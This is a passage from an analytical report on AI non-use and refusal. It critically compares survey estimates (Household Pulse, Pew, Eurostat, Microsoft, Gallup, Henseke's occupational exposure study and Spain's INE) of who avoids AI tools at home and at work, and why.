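Asian Americans are an exception to the pattern, as they use AI more than any other racial group in the survey and their non-users are the least likely to have refused, by 35 points. Ford and Ford call this the most precisely estimated result in their model, but it must depend on few people. Asian adults make up 6.5 percent of the weighted sample and 22 percent of them are non-users, which is roughly a hundred respondents before the "not sure" answers are dropped. I would trust the direction of the difference but not its size. The results for Hispanic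 and Black non-users point the same way, though the Hispanic result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance and the Black result just misses it.

### What the Household Pulse figures leave out

The biggest limitation is the household question, which misses anyone who refuses AI but lives with a user. It probably misses more women than men, because women use AI somewhat less, so when only one partner in a couple uses it, that partner is more often the man. If so, the true difference in refusal between the sexes may be larger than 7.5 points.

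The question also defined AI broadly. According to the Atlanta Regional Commission, a planning agency that analysed the same data, its examples included virtual assistants and online translation tools as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who refuses to use chatbots but asks a phone's assistant for factual information could therefore have counted as a user. A household counted as a non-user only if, as far as the respondent knew, nobody in it had used even these older tools for any of the listed purposes. Respondents may have missed some use, because people don't always notice when they are using AI. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that only 21.6 percent of adults in households that used AI felt they controlled when they were using it.

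The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) describes an online survey with a sample of about 30,000 households, and the public data file holds 7,485 responses. People who never answer web surveys presumably include many with no internet connection, and perhaps some who distrust technology companies and government forms. Including the first group would add passive non-users and including the second would add refusers, but no one knows which group is larger.

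This weakens one of Ford and Ford's main conclusions, that the American divide over AI comes from education and skills rather than access. They base this partly on their finding that people in metropolitan areas were no more likely to use AI than others after the regression accounted for education, income and other factors. (Without those adjustments, AI use does look higher in cities. The Atlanta Regional Commission found it in 66.5 percent of households in greater Atlanta and 56.1 percent nationally.) Ford and Ford may well be right, but an online survey is a poor way to find out whether lack of internet access keeps people from AI.

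Finally, the survey did not ask refusers why they had refused, so its results don't distinguish a translator who fears for her trade from someone who worries about his bank details. Ford and Ford's remarks about rebellion and workplace grievance are guesses, and they mostly present them that way.

### How many adults refuse

The estimate that 14 percent of adults refuse AI comes from multiplying the share of adults who were non-users by the share of non-users who had opted out:

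0.429 × 0.324 = 0.139

The lower estimate of 11 percent assumes that none of the non-users who answered "Not sure" had opted out. Those who gave other answers were 78 percent of non-users, so refusers would be 0.78 × 0.324, or 25.3 percent, of non-users and 10.8 percent of adults. If everyone who was unsure had opted out, refusers would be 47 percent of non-users and 20 percent of adults. People who aren't sure whether they have opted out probably haven't made much of a decision, so the true share for this survey should be closer to 11 percent than to 20. A share of 11 to 14 percent is around 30 to 37 million American adults.

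In Ford and Ford's regression, education hardly predicts refusal *among non-users*. But people who never went to college are far more likely than graduates to be non-users, so refusers are probably more common among them too. The figures below are rough, because they combine Ford and Ford's rates of non-use with their estimated differences in refusal as if those differences applied directly to the raw groups.

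| Group | Do not use AI | Refusers, as a share of the group's non-users | Refusers, as a share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Graduate degree | 20% | 36% | 7% |
| Women | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| Men | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| Teleworkers | 20% | 42% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 49% | 31% | 15% |
| Aged 70 and over | 63% | 17% | 11% |
| Under 70 | 40% | 37% | 15% |

Teleworkers who don't use AI are more likely than other non-users to have refused it, but teleworkers overall are only about half as likely as other people to be refusers. Less educated refusers outnumber the highly educated conscientious objectors who often appear in newspaper articles about rejecting AI. On these estimates, more than two in five refusers have no college education. Women are more likely than men to be non-users, and female non-users are more likely than male ones to have refused AI,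 so about one woman in six is a refuser, compared with about one man in nine.

How much people lose by refusing AI tools depends on who refuses. If most refusers have jobs in which AI is of little use, most of them lose little, even if a programmer or translator might lose a lot.

### Countries

These sources separate refusers from other non-users only for the United States. For other countries they report only levels of use, which vary widely. Eurostat found that use of generative AI in the EU in 2025 ranged from 18 percent in Romania to 48 percent in Denmark, with Italy at 20 percent, Bulgaria at 23 percent and Finland at 46 percent. Norway, outside the EU, was at 56 percent.

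Some of these differences vary between sources. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use in the second half of 2025 at 28.7 percent in Denmark and 27.8 percent in Italy, a gap of about one point, compared with 28 points in Eurostat's survey. The two sources define use differently, but that should not change the gap between two countries so much. One possible cause is that Microsoft only partly covers Apple devices, so it would miss more AI use in Denmark if Danes own more of these devices than Italians do. Eurostat's survey is the safer source for comparisons within Europe because its interviewers asked people directly.

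Microsoft's estimates are more useful for comparing continents. Microsoft divides the world into a Global North and a Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer countries. It published its figures for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September, and IT之家 reported them.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
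| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the two groups of countries is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasises, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. Both groups are growing at about the same proportional rate from different starting points.

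AI use varies far more between individual countries than the averages do. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 percent in Singapore and 13.4 percent in Thailand, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. IT之家 gives 70.1 percent for the Emirates, which was Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter. The United States, home to most of the best-known chatbots, ranked 21st at 33.0 percent. AFP put China at 16.4 percent in the first quarter but noted that Microsoft lacked consolidated data for the country.

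### Whether low use means refusal

A country can have few AI users because its people refuse, because they see no need, or because they can't get online. Microsoft's own figures allow a rough test of access. In the Global North 90.1 percent of people use the internet, and in the Global South 65.7 percent do. Everyone who uses a chatbot is online, so we can divide:

North: 27.5 / 90.1 = 30.5 percent of people online use AI
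South: 15.4 / 65.7 = 23.4 percent of people online use AI

People in the Global North are 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the Global South. Among people who are online, they are 1.3 times as likely. Dividing each region's rate of AI use by its share of people with basic digital skills instead (70.1 percent in the North and 48.2 percent in the South) lowers the ratio to about 1.2. Lack of access and skills therefore accounts for most of the difference between rich and poor countries, at least arithmetically. But poorer countries also differ in other ways, such as how many people have office jobs, and this calculation can't separate the effect of an internet connection from the effects of those differences.

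Language accounts for some of the remaining difference between countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training AI, have lower use even after adjusting for income and internet access. In Japan, Microsoft's estimate of use rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while AI models were getting much better at Japanese. On one standard test of knowledge across many subjects, accuracy in Japanese went from about 50 percent with a 2023 model to about 80 percent with a 2024 one, and on a harder version GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Microsoft says this improvement helped drive adoption, but it sells AI products and so has an interest in that explanation, and the Japanese government was also introducing policies to promote AI at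 the time. If better Japanese did bring in new users, those people had not been refusing AI on principle.

High use among young people in poorer countries is the most striking evidence against interpreting low use as refusal. *Europe falls behind in AI adoption*, by Desmarais for Euronews, describes a survey by the OECD and Cisco of more than 14,000 people in 14 countries. People aged 18 to 35 in India, Brazil and South Africa were the keenest users. In India, 66 percent of respondents said they used generative AI regularly, compared with 25 percent in the Netherlands, the highest share in Europe, and 19 percent in Germany.

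The survey's two-thirds figure for AI use in India is probably too high. With about a thousand respondents per country and questions about internet use, the survey most likely reached Indians who are online and comfortable answering questionnaires, a younger and better-educated group than the country as a whole. Microsoft's method understates use in poorer countries, because it starts from desktop computers and many people there have only a phone. Both sources indicate that enthusiasm for AI isn't lacking there. Almost 60 percent of respondents from India, Brazil and South Africa planned to take AI training, while more than half of French respondents said they would not.

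Refusal might hold down national usage figures in Europe, where access is good and the OECD and Cisco survey found people more sceptical. But differences in scepticism between European countries don't match differences in use. The Dutch were the most regular users in Europe in that survey and also the least convinced, with 44 percent calling generative AI at least somewhat useful. Half of Germans called it useful, yet they used it least. Most non-users in the EU told Eurostat that they had no need for generative AI, which doesn't sound much like refusal. Eurostat's published summary gives these reasons only for the EU as a whole, so they can't explain why Italy has less than half of Denmark's use.

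Refusal probably explains less than half of the gap in AI use between the United States and Singapore. Microsoft puts use at 33.0 percent in the United States and 64.3 percent in Singapore. Both countries are rich, and most people in both are online. If all the American refusers, 14 percent of adults, took up AI and use in Singapore stayed the same, American use would reach about 47 percent, still 17 points behind. The populations and dates behind these figures don't match exactly, and Singapore must have refusers too, so the comparison overstates the effect of refusal. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in work, schooling, government promotion and habit.

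### Whether non-use is shrinking

Nearly every source shows the share of non-users falling with each round of measurement. Pew found that 33 percent of American adults used chatbots in 2024 and 49 percent did in 2026, even though the second survey asked a stricter question. Microsoft reports that use among working-age people worldwide rose from 15.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 18.8 percent a year later, with increases in almost every economy it covers. In South Korea, use rose from about 26 percent to 40.6 percent over the same period.

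A third method gives similar results. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) takes estimates of unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb and divides them by population. In the countries that belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, the average share rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026. In Singapore it rose from 36 to 63 percent, close to Microsoft's 63.4 percent for the first quarter. This agreement is reassuring because the methods have little in common. Mollins and colleagues warn that their data depend on Similarweb's sampling, may be less reliable for small countries, and leave out AI inside other software.

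One survey, by contrast, found that AI chatbot use had fallen. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports on a 2026 questionnaire by its parent company, the publisher Future. Of 1,008 respondents, 30 percent said they did not use AI chatbots at all. The article calls this a 24 percent jump from the year before, which, as a relative increase, means a rise from about 24 percent of respondents. The share who used chatbots several times a day fell from about 20 to 14 percent.

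The article doesn't say how Future found its respondents, some of whom read the company's own magazines and websites. More than 42 percent of those readers used generative AI daily, roughly double the share among other respondents. A six-point change is more than chance would usually produce between two random samples of similar size, but a second sample with fewer Future readers would show falling use even if nobody had changed their habits. Compared with Pew's random sample of American adults and two measures of what people do online, this survey is weak evidence that non-use is growing. It may be better evidence that some heavy users are cutting back, which the adoption figures can't detect, since a person who goes from ten chats a day to one a month still counts as a user.

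Two-thirds of the Americans who never use chatbots told Pew that they were unlikely to start within 12 months. Another 16 percent thought it somewhat likely, 5 percent extremely or very likely, and 12 percent were not sure. If everyone who thought it at least somewhat likely did start, and no current users stopped, non-use would fall from 51 percent of adults to about 40 percent by February 2027. People are not good at predicting such changes, and a new phone or job can introduce someone to a chatbot they weren't looking for.

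There is no comparable trend for refusal, because the Household Pulse figure is a single reading from June 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since then. But if passive non-users keep trying chatbots and refusers do not, refusers will make up a growing share of non-users. For example, if refusers stay at 14 percent of adults while total non-use falls from 43 percent to 30, they would go from a third of non-users to nearly half without anyone new having refused. Something similar happened with the internet in Britain, where a growing share of a shrinking offline group said they weren't interested. A newspaper could easily report such a change as a growing backlash.

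## Workplace surveys: occupations and employers

In the United States, AI use at work varies widely by industry. Gallup found that 44 percent of employees in technology used AI every day in August 2026, compared with 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services, and 8 to 17 percent in the seven other industries. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and questions members online. It names no outside sponsor for the poll.

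These daily-use figures can't show which jobs have the most non-users, because they group people who use a chatbot once a week with people who have never used one. Industries also include very different jobs. A bank, for example, employs both analysts and security guards. Researchers have to look at occupations to find out which jobs non-users do and whether AI would be useful in those jobs.

### Occupational exposure

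Occupational exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could speed up or do. Researchers usually take a list of tasks and rate each on whether a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could cut the time it takes. Drafting a contract would rate high and emptying a bin would rate low.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used an index that he and several colleagues had built this way. They took the tasks that people reported in the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills and had language models rate them. Each worker's score depended on how exposed the tasks were and how often the worker did them. The researchers then marked the top fifth of jobs as highly exposed and scored each occupation by its share of such jobs:

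occupation's exposure = (its workers in highly exposed jobs) / (all its workers)

If 60 of every 100 accountants had highly exposed jobs, accountancy would score 0.6. IT professionals and technicians scored highest, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals, a group that includes solicitors and translators. Refuse workers and food preparation assistants scored lowest.

The index is coarse. Solicitors and translators get the same score because they belong to the same broad group, and a lawyer in Kosovo gets the same score as one in Sweden. Henseke found much the same pattern after repeating the main analysis with human ratings, which eases the concern that using language models to judge what language models can do is circular.

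### How well exposure predicts use

Henseke applied the index to the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which the EU agency Eurofound runs. Interviewers questioned a random sample of about 36,600 employees and self-employed people face to face in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of that year. They asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. Overall, 12 percent said yes. The share ranged from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

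In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5 percent of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25 percent in the most exposed fifth. Henseke acknowledges that these levels are out of date but expects the pattern of who uses AI to last longer.

So the jobs with the most non-users are those in which AI has least to offer, and most people in them, such as bus drivers, can hardly have refused a tool they had no occasion to use. But three-quarters of workers in the most exposed jobs didn't use AI either. If the five groups are equal in size, the most exposed fifth of jobs contained about 17 percent of all non-users and the least exposed fifth about 22 percent. Non-users were spread almost evenly across jobs in early 2024 because so few people anywhere had started using AI. Having no use for AI can't explain why most solicitors and translators didn't use it. They may have refused, or they may have lacked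 awareness, skill or their employer's permission, but the interviewers did not ask which.

Some of the link between exposure and use comes from the kinds of people and firms found in exposed occupations. To separate these, Henseke estimated an equation of roughly this form:

chance of using AI = β × exposure + effects of personal and job characteristics + effect of country

Exposure is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how far occupations typically lie from the average. When Henseke compared people of the same age and sex in the same country, one standard deviation more exposure went with a 10.1-percentage-point higher chance of using AI. The difference fell to 6.6 points after adjusting for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points after also adjusting for workplace size, industry and employment status. The fullest model accounted for about 23 percent of the variation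 in who used AI, so exposure predicts differences between groups of workers much better than it predicts whether a particular person uses AI.

In Romania and Portugal, even people in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI. The strength of the link between exposure and use depended mostly on how many of a country's workers spent nearly all their time at a computer (a correlation of 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, the link was stronger where more workers had received training in the past year. National output per worker made no further difference. This suggests that much of the non-use in low-adoption countries was passive, though 35 countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

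### Workers with a say in decisions

Henseke found that workers with more influence over how their workplace runs used AI more, on average, than those with less, though they were presumably freer to turn it down. He measured influence by how often employers consulted workers before setting objectives, involved them in improving work processes, and let them affect important decisions and apply their own ideas.

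The effect of influence on AI use grew with exposure. In an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average, the gap in AI use between two employees who differed by one standard deviation in influence was 1.6 points wider than in an occupation of average exposure. This estimate allows for education, training and the kind of work they did. Control over the order, method and speed of one's own tasks made no clear difference once Henseke accounted for the other factors.

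The effect is small, and influence may partly reflect rank, since a broad occupation can include both a trainee and the head of her department. Even so, the general pattern in Europe in 2024 was not that powerless workers took up AI under orders while respected professionals declined it, though that may happen in particular firms or professions.

### The gender gap in exposed jobs

In the same data, 13.8 percent of men and 9.7 percent of women used AI at work. The gap widened to 5.6 percentage points when Henseke compared men and women with the same education and length of service, and narrowed to 4.0 when he also accounted for occupation, job content, industry and workplace size. He found almost no gap in the least exposed fifth of jobs. In the most exposed fifth, men were 7.5 points more likely to use AI than women in the same broad occupation.

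The gender gap is concentrated in exposed jobs partly because it can't be wide in percentage points where only 1.5 percent of people use AI. Where nearly 25 percent do, a 7.5-point gap means that women were about a quarter less likely than men to use it, compared with 29.5 percent less likely across the whole workforce. So the proportional gap may be no bigger in exposed jobs than elsewhere, but these are the jobs in which not using AI could disadvantage a worker most.

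It isn't clear how many of these women had refused. Ford and Ford's American figures suggest that some had, since they show more refusal among female non-users than male ones. But Henseke cites Danish research in which women more often said they needed training, which sounds like passive non-use. The gap may also be temporary. Henseke notes that Alexander Bick and colleagues, who compared Europe with the United States, found much smaller differences between men and women by late 2025.

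### What managers and employers change

In workplaces that offer AI tools, use rises with rank. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees. In organisations that offered AI, 67 percent of leaders used it at least a few times a week, compared with 52 percent of managers, 50 percent of project managers and 46 percent of individual contributors, who manage neither staff nor projects. Kemp attributes this to the work leaders and managers do, which is mostly writing, planning and analysing at a desk and so suits the tools.

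Access may matter too. According to CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, the research and advisory company Gartner thinks managers and executives get workplace AI most easily, while individual contributors are "underserved with support and guidance". Both explanations could hold even if individual contributors are no more hostile to AI than managers are. The 54 percent of individual contributors who were not frequent users also include people who use AI a few times a month.

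Gallup found much larger differences according to how employees described their workplace. The table shows the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a week in organisations that make it available.

| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Frequent users among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with our systems and processes | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
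| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

Kemp writes that managers' support is critical in driving employees' decisions to use AI. That may be true, but the survey can't establish it. Each respondent reported both her manager's support and her own use, and someone who likes AI is more likely to notice and remember encouragement. Managers also have more reason to promote AI to programmers than to warehouse staff, so the type of work could explain both the support and the use. Keen users may also look for jobs under managers who share their enthusiasm.

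Gallup also has a commercial interest here, since it advises companies on managing people. On its page about these data, it recommends that organisations wanting more AI use start by equipping their managers. A large employer could test this better by training a random half of its managers to support AI and then comparing the teams.

Economists disagree about how much employers affect whether workers use AI. Henseke reports that Bick and colleagues found encouragement from employers to be the main reason Americans used AI more than Europeans. Henseke himself puts more weight on workers' own skills, the kind of work they do and their say in decisions. His data can't settle the question, because the European interviewers did not ask whether employers encouraged or banned AI. Both accounts offer some evidence that employers play a part, since the share of workers using AI in a given industry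 and country closely tracked the share of firms that had introduced it (a correlation of 0.86), though it may have been the staff who led their firms to adopt AI rather than the reverse.

Colleagues can matter as much as managers. In a July 2025 survey of 2,986 employees, Gartner (2025) found that 37 percent could use AI but didn't because their co-workers weren't using it. These employees have not refused AI in any strong sense, and some would presumably start if their co-workers did. A supportive manager might also persuade them, but would have a harder time persuading the non-users who told Gallup that they had ethical objections.

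Gallup also reports an "adoption lag" between the 49 percent of employees who said in August 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI and the 32 percent who used it at least a few times a week. This lag doesn't measure how many people avoid the AI their company provides, because the two groups need not overlap. In the same month, 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, so at least 4 percent of employees used it even though, as far as they knew, their employer hadn't integrated it.

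### Staff who work around company AI

Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Most of you are rejecting AI*, reports on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a company whose software guides employees through other software. In the previous 30 days, more than 54 percent had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, and another 33 percent had not used AI at all. Lichtenberg combines these into a headline figure of about 80 percent of workers "avoiding or rejecting" AI.

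The two shares add up to 87 percent, and Lichtenberg doesn't explain the difference. Adding them is a mistake anyway. A solicitor who had a chatbot summarise forty judgments in a month, but gave up on its draft of one letter and wrote her own, could truthfully say that she had bypassed it. The 54 percent probably includes many regular users like her, and the 33 percent includes people who never had a reason to use AI or whose employers didn't offer it. The reported results also don't show that staff hid what they were doing from their managers.

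WalkMe also benefits when executives worry that staff are ignoring expensive software. Lichtenberg doesn't say how the company found its respondents or how many were executives. The survey is reasonable evidence that people with AI tools often choose to do a task without them, but it gives little indication of how many have given up on the tools altogether.

Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, surveyed a similar mixture of people with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Angelo (2026) describes the survey in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, another *Fortune* article. The sample was 2,400 office and professional workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them top executives. Among employees, 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, compared with 44 percent among Generation Z, the youngest workers.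 Angelo does not say how participants were recruited.

"Sabotage" here includes putting confidential company information into public AI tools and using unapproved AI tools. People who do either are using AI, sometimes eagerly. The term also covers refusing to use AI, tampering with performance reviews and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, but Angelo gives no separate figure for any of these, so the share who refused could be anything from a tiny fraction to nearly all of the 29 percent.

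Other evidence suggests that unofficial use is common. Gartner (2026) surveyed 574 Australian employees early in the year and found that 38 percent had employers who expected them to use AI. Of that group, 85 percent had AI tools from work, and 86 percent used personal ones to work faster or handle harder tasks. If the saboteurs in Writer's survey were mostly people like these, the survey measured impatience with company software more than opposition to AI.

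Covert avoidance of AI tools is hard to measure with a questionnaire, because staff whose managers penalise non-use have a reason to hide it, even from a pollster. Computer logs would identify staff who never opened the company chatbot, but not those who opened it for appearance's sake and then did their work without it.

### Gartner's 47 percent

*47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail* (Blake, 2026), published on 10 October by the trade site Auton AI News, reports that 47 percent of workers who were expected to use AI were "actively resisting it", mainly because they feared losing their jobs. Blake attributes the figure to a Gartner survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries, which the company presented at a conference for personnel managers in London.

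The setting matches Gartner's (2026) announcement of a London conference for 6–8 October. But Blake links only to Gartner's home page, and searches found no Gartner release or report containing the figure. Without the wording of Gartner's question, readers can't tell whether "actively resisting" meant refusing to use AI, complaining about it, or using it reluctantly.

Even if the 47 percent figure is accurate, it applies only to workers whose employers expected them to use AI. The headline wrongly applies it to all workers. In Gartner's Australian survey, 62 percent of employees were not expected to use AI. If the same were true across the 40 countries, the resisters would make up about 18 percent of all workers (0.47 × 0.38), and fewer if some of them used AI while objecting to it.

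Gartner's earlier results also make it hard to believe that nearly half of workers refuse AI. In December 2025 Gartner reported that 65 percent of employees were excited about using AI at work. It blamed companies' small gains from AI on executives who rushed the tools in, not on resistance from staff. The two surveys covered different groups at different times, but if both figures held for the same people, at least 12 percent would have been both excited about AI and actively resisting it.

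## The reasons people give

Most people who don't use AI say they have no need for it or interest in it. Survey results differ on almost every other reason. In Pew's poll, 79 percent of American non-users said worries about their personal information were a reason, but only 7 percent of European non-users gave privacy as their reason in Eurostat's survey. Much of this difference comes from how the pollsters asked the question.

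### What each survey asked

In its questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked non-users whether each of five things was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason why they did not use chatbots. The five came in random order. Gottfried and colleagues report the results.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of interest | 60% | 23% | 83% |
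| Worry about what happens to their personal data | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Doubt that the answers are accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Not knowing how to use a chatbot | 29% | 26% | 55% |
| Fear of being judged | 3% | 11% | 14% |

The last column adds up to 307 percent, so the average non-user accepted about three of the five reasons. At least 62 percent must have accepted both lack of interest and privacy.

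Pew's list of reasons did not include ethics, the environment or jobs. A translator who refuses to use chatbots because of their effect on her trade could only have said she was "not interested". The 83 percent who gave that answer therefore include people who have thought a great deal about chatbots as well as people who have never thought about them.

Eurostat asked people only for their "main reason" for not using AI and had them tick one of five. It did this to save space, because EU rules cap the whole technology survey at 139 variables, according to *Measuring how people use AI*, a presentation by a Eurostat official (Attwenger, 2024).

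Spain's national statistics office, INE, offered the same five reasons, but its shares add up to 207 percent, so it evidently counted every reason a person gave. INE's *Survey on Equipment and Use of Information and Communication Technologies* (2025) sampled 26,862 homes and collected answers by phone and online between 31 March and 13 July 2025. The next table compares the reasons in INE's data with those in Eurostat's. Eurostat's figure for "other" is the share that remains after the four reasons it published.

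| Reason for not using generative AI | EU, main reason only | Spain, every reason given |
|---|---|---|
| No need | 64% | 67.1% |
| Did not know how to use it | 14% | 43.4% |
| Did not know it existed | 9% | 24.7% |
| Privacy, security or safety | 7% | 43.8% |
| Other | about 6% | 27.8% |

The share of people who say they have no need for AI is almost the same in both columns, but every other reason is at least two and a half times as common in Spain. Unless Spaniards are very different from other Europeans, people who see no need for AI nearly always consider that their main reason, and also mention privacy or lack of skill when they can give more than one reason.

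In the Spanish data, 44 percent of non-users who had not finished primary school did not know the tools existed, compared with 13 percent of non-users with doctorates. Pensioners were about as likely as people in work to say they had no need for AI (67 and 68 percent), but more of them did not know how to use it (53 percent, against 40 percent). This casts some doubt on the idea that retired people stay away mainly because they have few occasions to use a chatbot.

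The share who mentioned concern about privacy varied much less. It was 40 percent among students, 42 percent among people in work and 48 percent among pensioners. Only people with very little schooling mentioned it much less often.

Some of these answers are hard to believe. INE's table appears to have swapped its labels for IT workers and everyone else, because it puts 11.8 million of Spain's 12 million employed non-users in IT. With the labels corrected, 13.5 percent of IT workers who didn't use generative AI said they hadn't known it existed. The sample can't have included many more than a hundred of these non-users, and a few of them probably agreed with whatever reason the survey offered.

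A South Korean government survey of 50,750 people aged three and over found a similar pattern. *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* (Lee, 2026), a blog post that draws on press coverage of the survey, reports that 55.5 percent had not used generative AI and that 49.5 percent of these non-users cited a lack of interest or need. About a quarter of non-users in their sixties and older said they did not know how to use it.

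Gallup's figures come from its February 2026 survey of American employees and cover only people whose employer makes AI available. The non-users Gallup asked could have used AI, so they are closer to refusers than the non-users in the other surveys are. Kemp also gives the answers of infrequent users, who use AI at work less than a few times a week.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
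| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Employees could evidently give more than one reason here too. Some also mentioned fear of being replaced or feeling unprepared, according to *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026), a report on the same data for the news site Semafor.

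Gallup's survey is the most informative of these because of its second column. A worry that keeps people from using AI should be much rarer among those who use it. Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness pass this test, as both are more than one and a half times as common among non-users. Privacy concerns barely pass, and employees who worry about data seem to use AI anyway, though not very often.

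A weakness of the comparison is that using AI can change people's opinions of it. An accountant who starts using AI because her manager asks her to may talk herself out of her ethical objections. Gallup would then find fewer objectors among users even if objections had never stopped anyone from using AI.

### Why privacy gets 7 percent in one survey and 79 in another

The range for privacy looks less strange once the answer formats stand side by side.

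| Survey | What people could answer | What the privacy item covered | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | One main reason out of five | Privacy, security or safety | 7% |
| Gallup | Several reasons | Data privacy, security and compliance at work | 43% |
| INE | Several reasons out of five | Privacy, security or protection | 44% |
| Pew, major reasons | A rating for each of five | How chatbots will use personal information | 54% |
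| Pew, major or minor reasons | A rating for each of five | How chatbots will use personal information | 79% |

The figure rises from 7 percent to 44 percent when respondents can give several answers instead of one. Eurostat and INE offered the same reasons in the same year, so the format probably explains most of the increase, although national differences may explain some of it.

Pew's format raised the figure further. People choosing from a list can skip the privacy item, but Pew's respondents had to rate it, and "minor reason" is an easy answer for someone who vaguely shares the worry. Those answers make up 24 of Pew's 79 points (the published figures don't quite add up because of rounding). The remaining difference between Spain's 44 percent and Pew's 54 could come from the format, the wording, the year or the country.

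The difference in wording cannot explain the low European figure, because Eurostat's item is broader than Pew's. It covers security and safety as well as personal information, so more people should choose it.

All of these numbers could be true of the same hundred non-users. Seventy-nine might have some worry about their data, 54 might think it serious, and seven might put it ahead of everything else. The bus driver would be one of the 79. He doesn't like the idea of a computer company knowing about his health, but he wouldn't use a chatbot even if it kept no records.

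The 7 percent figure is a better guide than the 79 percent figure to how many people would start using AI if companies solved the privacy problem. It is probably still too low, because reasons can combine. Someone who sees a small benefit in chatbots and a small risk to her bank details may tick "no need" but might try one if the risk went away.

The 7 percent is a share of people who have not used generative AI. As a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, it would be less than 5 percent. EIGE's *Individuals*, a copy of the Eurostat data kept by the European Institute for Gender Equality, lists three bases for the percentages: all individuals, recent internet users, and people who have not used generative AI.

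### Open answers against a list

A list can also suggest reasons people wouldn't have thought of themselves. *Taking no seriously* (Kaye, 2026) describes how Inflection AI, which sells AI, tested this by surveying 101 American adults who had not used a chatbot in the past week. They first explained in their own words whether that week was an exception, whether they had deliberately decided not to use one, or whether they had never tried one. On a later screen, they ticked all the reasons that applied from a list of 25.

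When people who opted out explained why in their own words, by far the most common reason was that they had no use for a chatbot. One wrote that ordinary Google searches were usually enough. Barely 7 percent mentioned the environment, and almost nobody mentioned data and privacy.

Respondents ticked an average of 6.2 reasons from the list. Environmental impact was the most common, at 62 percent, followed by the view that AI is overhyped and distracts from human connection, and then by distrust of AI companies and what they do with data. About half ticked data and privacy.

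The sample is tiny, and Kaye puts the margin of error at close to 10 points, but chance can't explain the difference between 7 percent and 62 percent, so the effect of the list is real for these people. About one in ten also volunteered that they sometimes used chatbots, so they were infrequent users who hadn't used one that week.

Kaye concludes that the list measured what people would agree with more than what had kept them away from chatbots. That is a fair reading of the ticked answers, but open answers are biased too, because people tend to type one short reason and stop. Inflection's first question was about last week, which invites a practical reply. The translator might well have written "I never use them", and nobody would have counted her as an ethical objector.

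Kaye also suggests that people cite the environment as a respectable way to express a vaguer distrust of the whole industry. This is less convincing, because people could report that distrust directly. The list had separate boxes for distrust of the companies and of their handling of data, and plenty of people ticked those too. A simpler explanation is that many people believe AI uses too much energy and water, and agree when someone mentions it, but seldom think of it when deciding how to look something up.

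Inflection would presumably prefer environmental objections to reflect some other concern. But Kaye advises companies not to try to argue non-users out of their position, which doesn't obviously serve a commercial interest.

The result also affects how to read the larger surveys. The environment doesn't appear in Pew's or Eurostat's results because neither offered it as a reason. If Pew had added it as a sixth item, most non-users might well have called it a reason, and newspapers would have reported it as a major cause of non-use.

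### Which reasons better tools would remove

The surveys group the reasons differently, but most fit into five kinds: seeing no benefit, distrusting the output, fearing a risk to oneself, objecting on behalf of other people, and being attached to the work itself. Not knowing how to use AI, or that it exists, falls outside these five because it explains passive non-use rather than refusal.

Seeing no benefit is the most common reason in the Pew, Eurostat and Spanish surveys. Better tools will change some of these people's minds, because a chatbot that couldn't do anything useful for a small builder in 2024 may be able to price a job for him now. But better tools won't help someone who has no task to hand over, and some people will carry on without AI because web searches are good enough for them.

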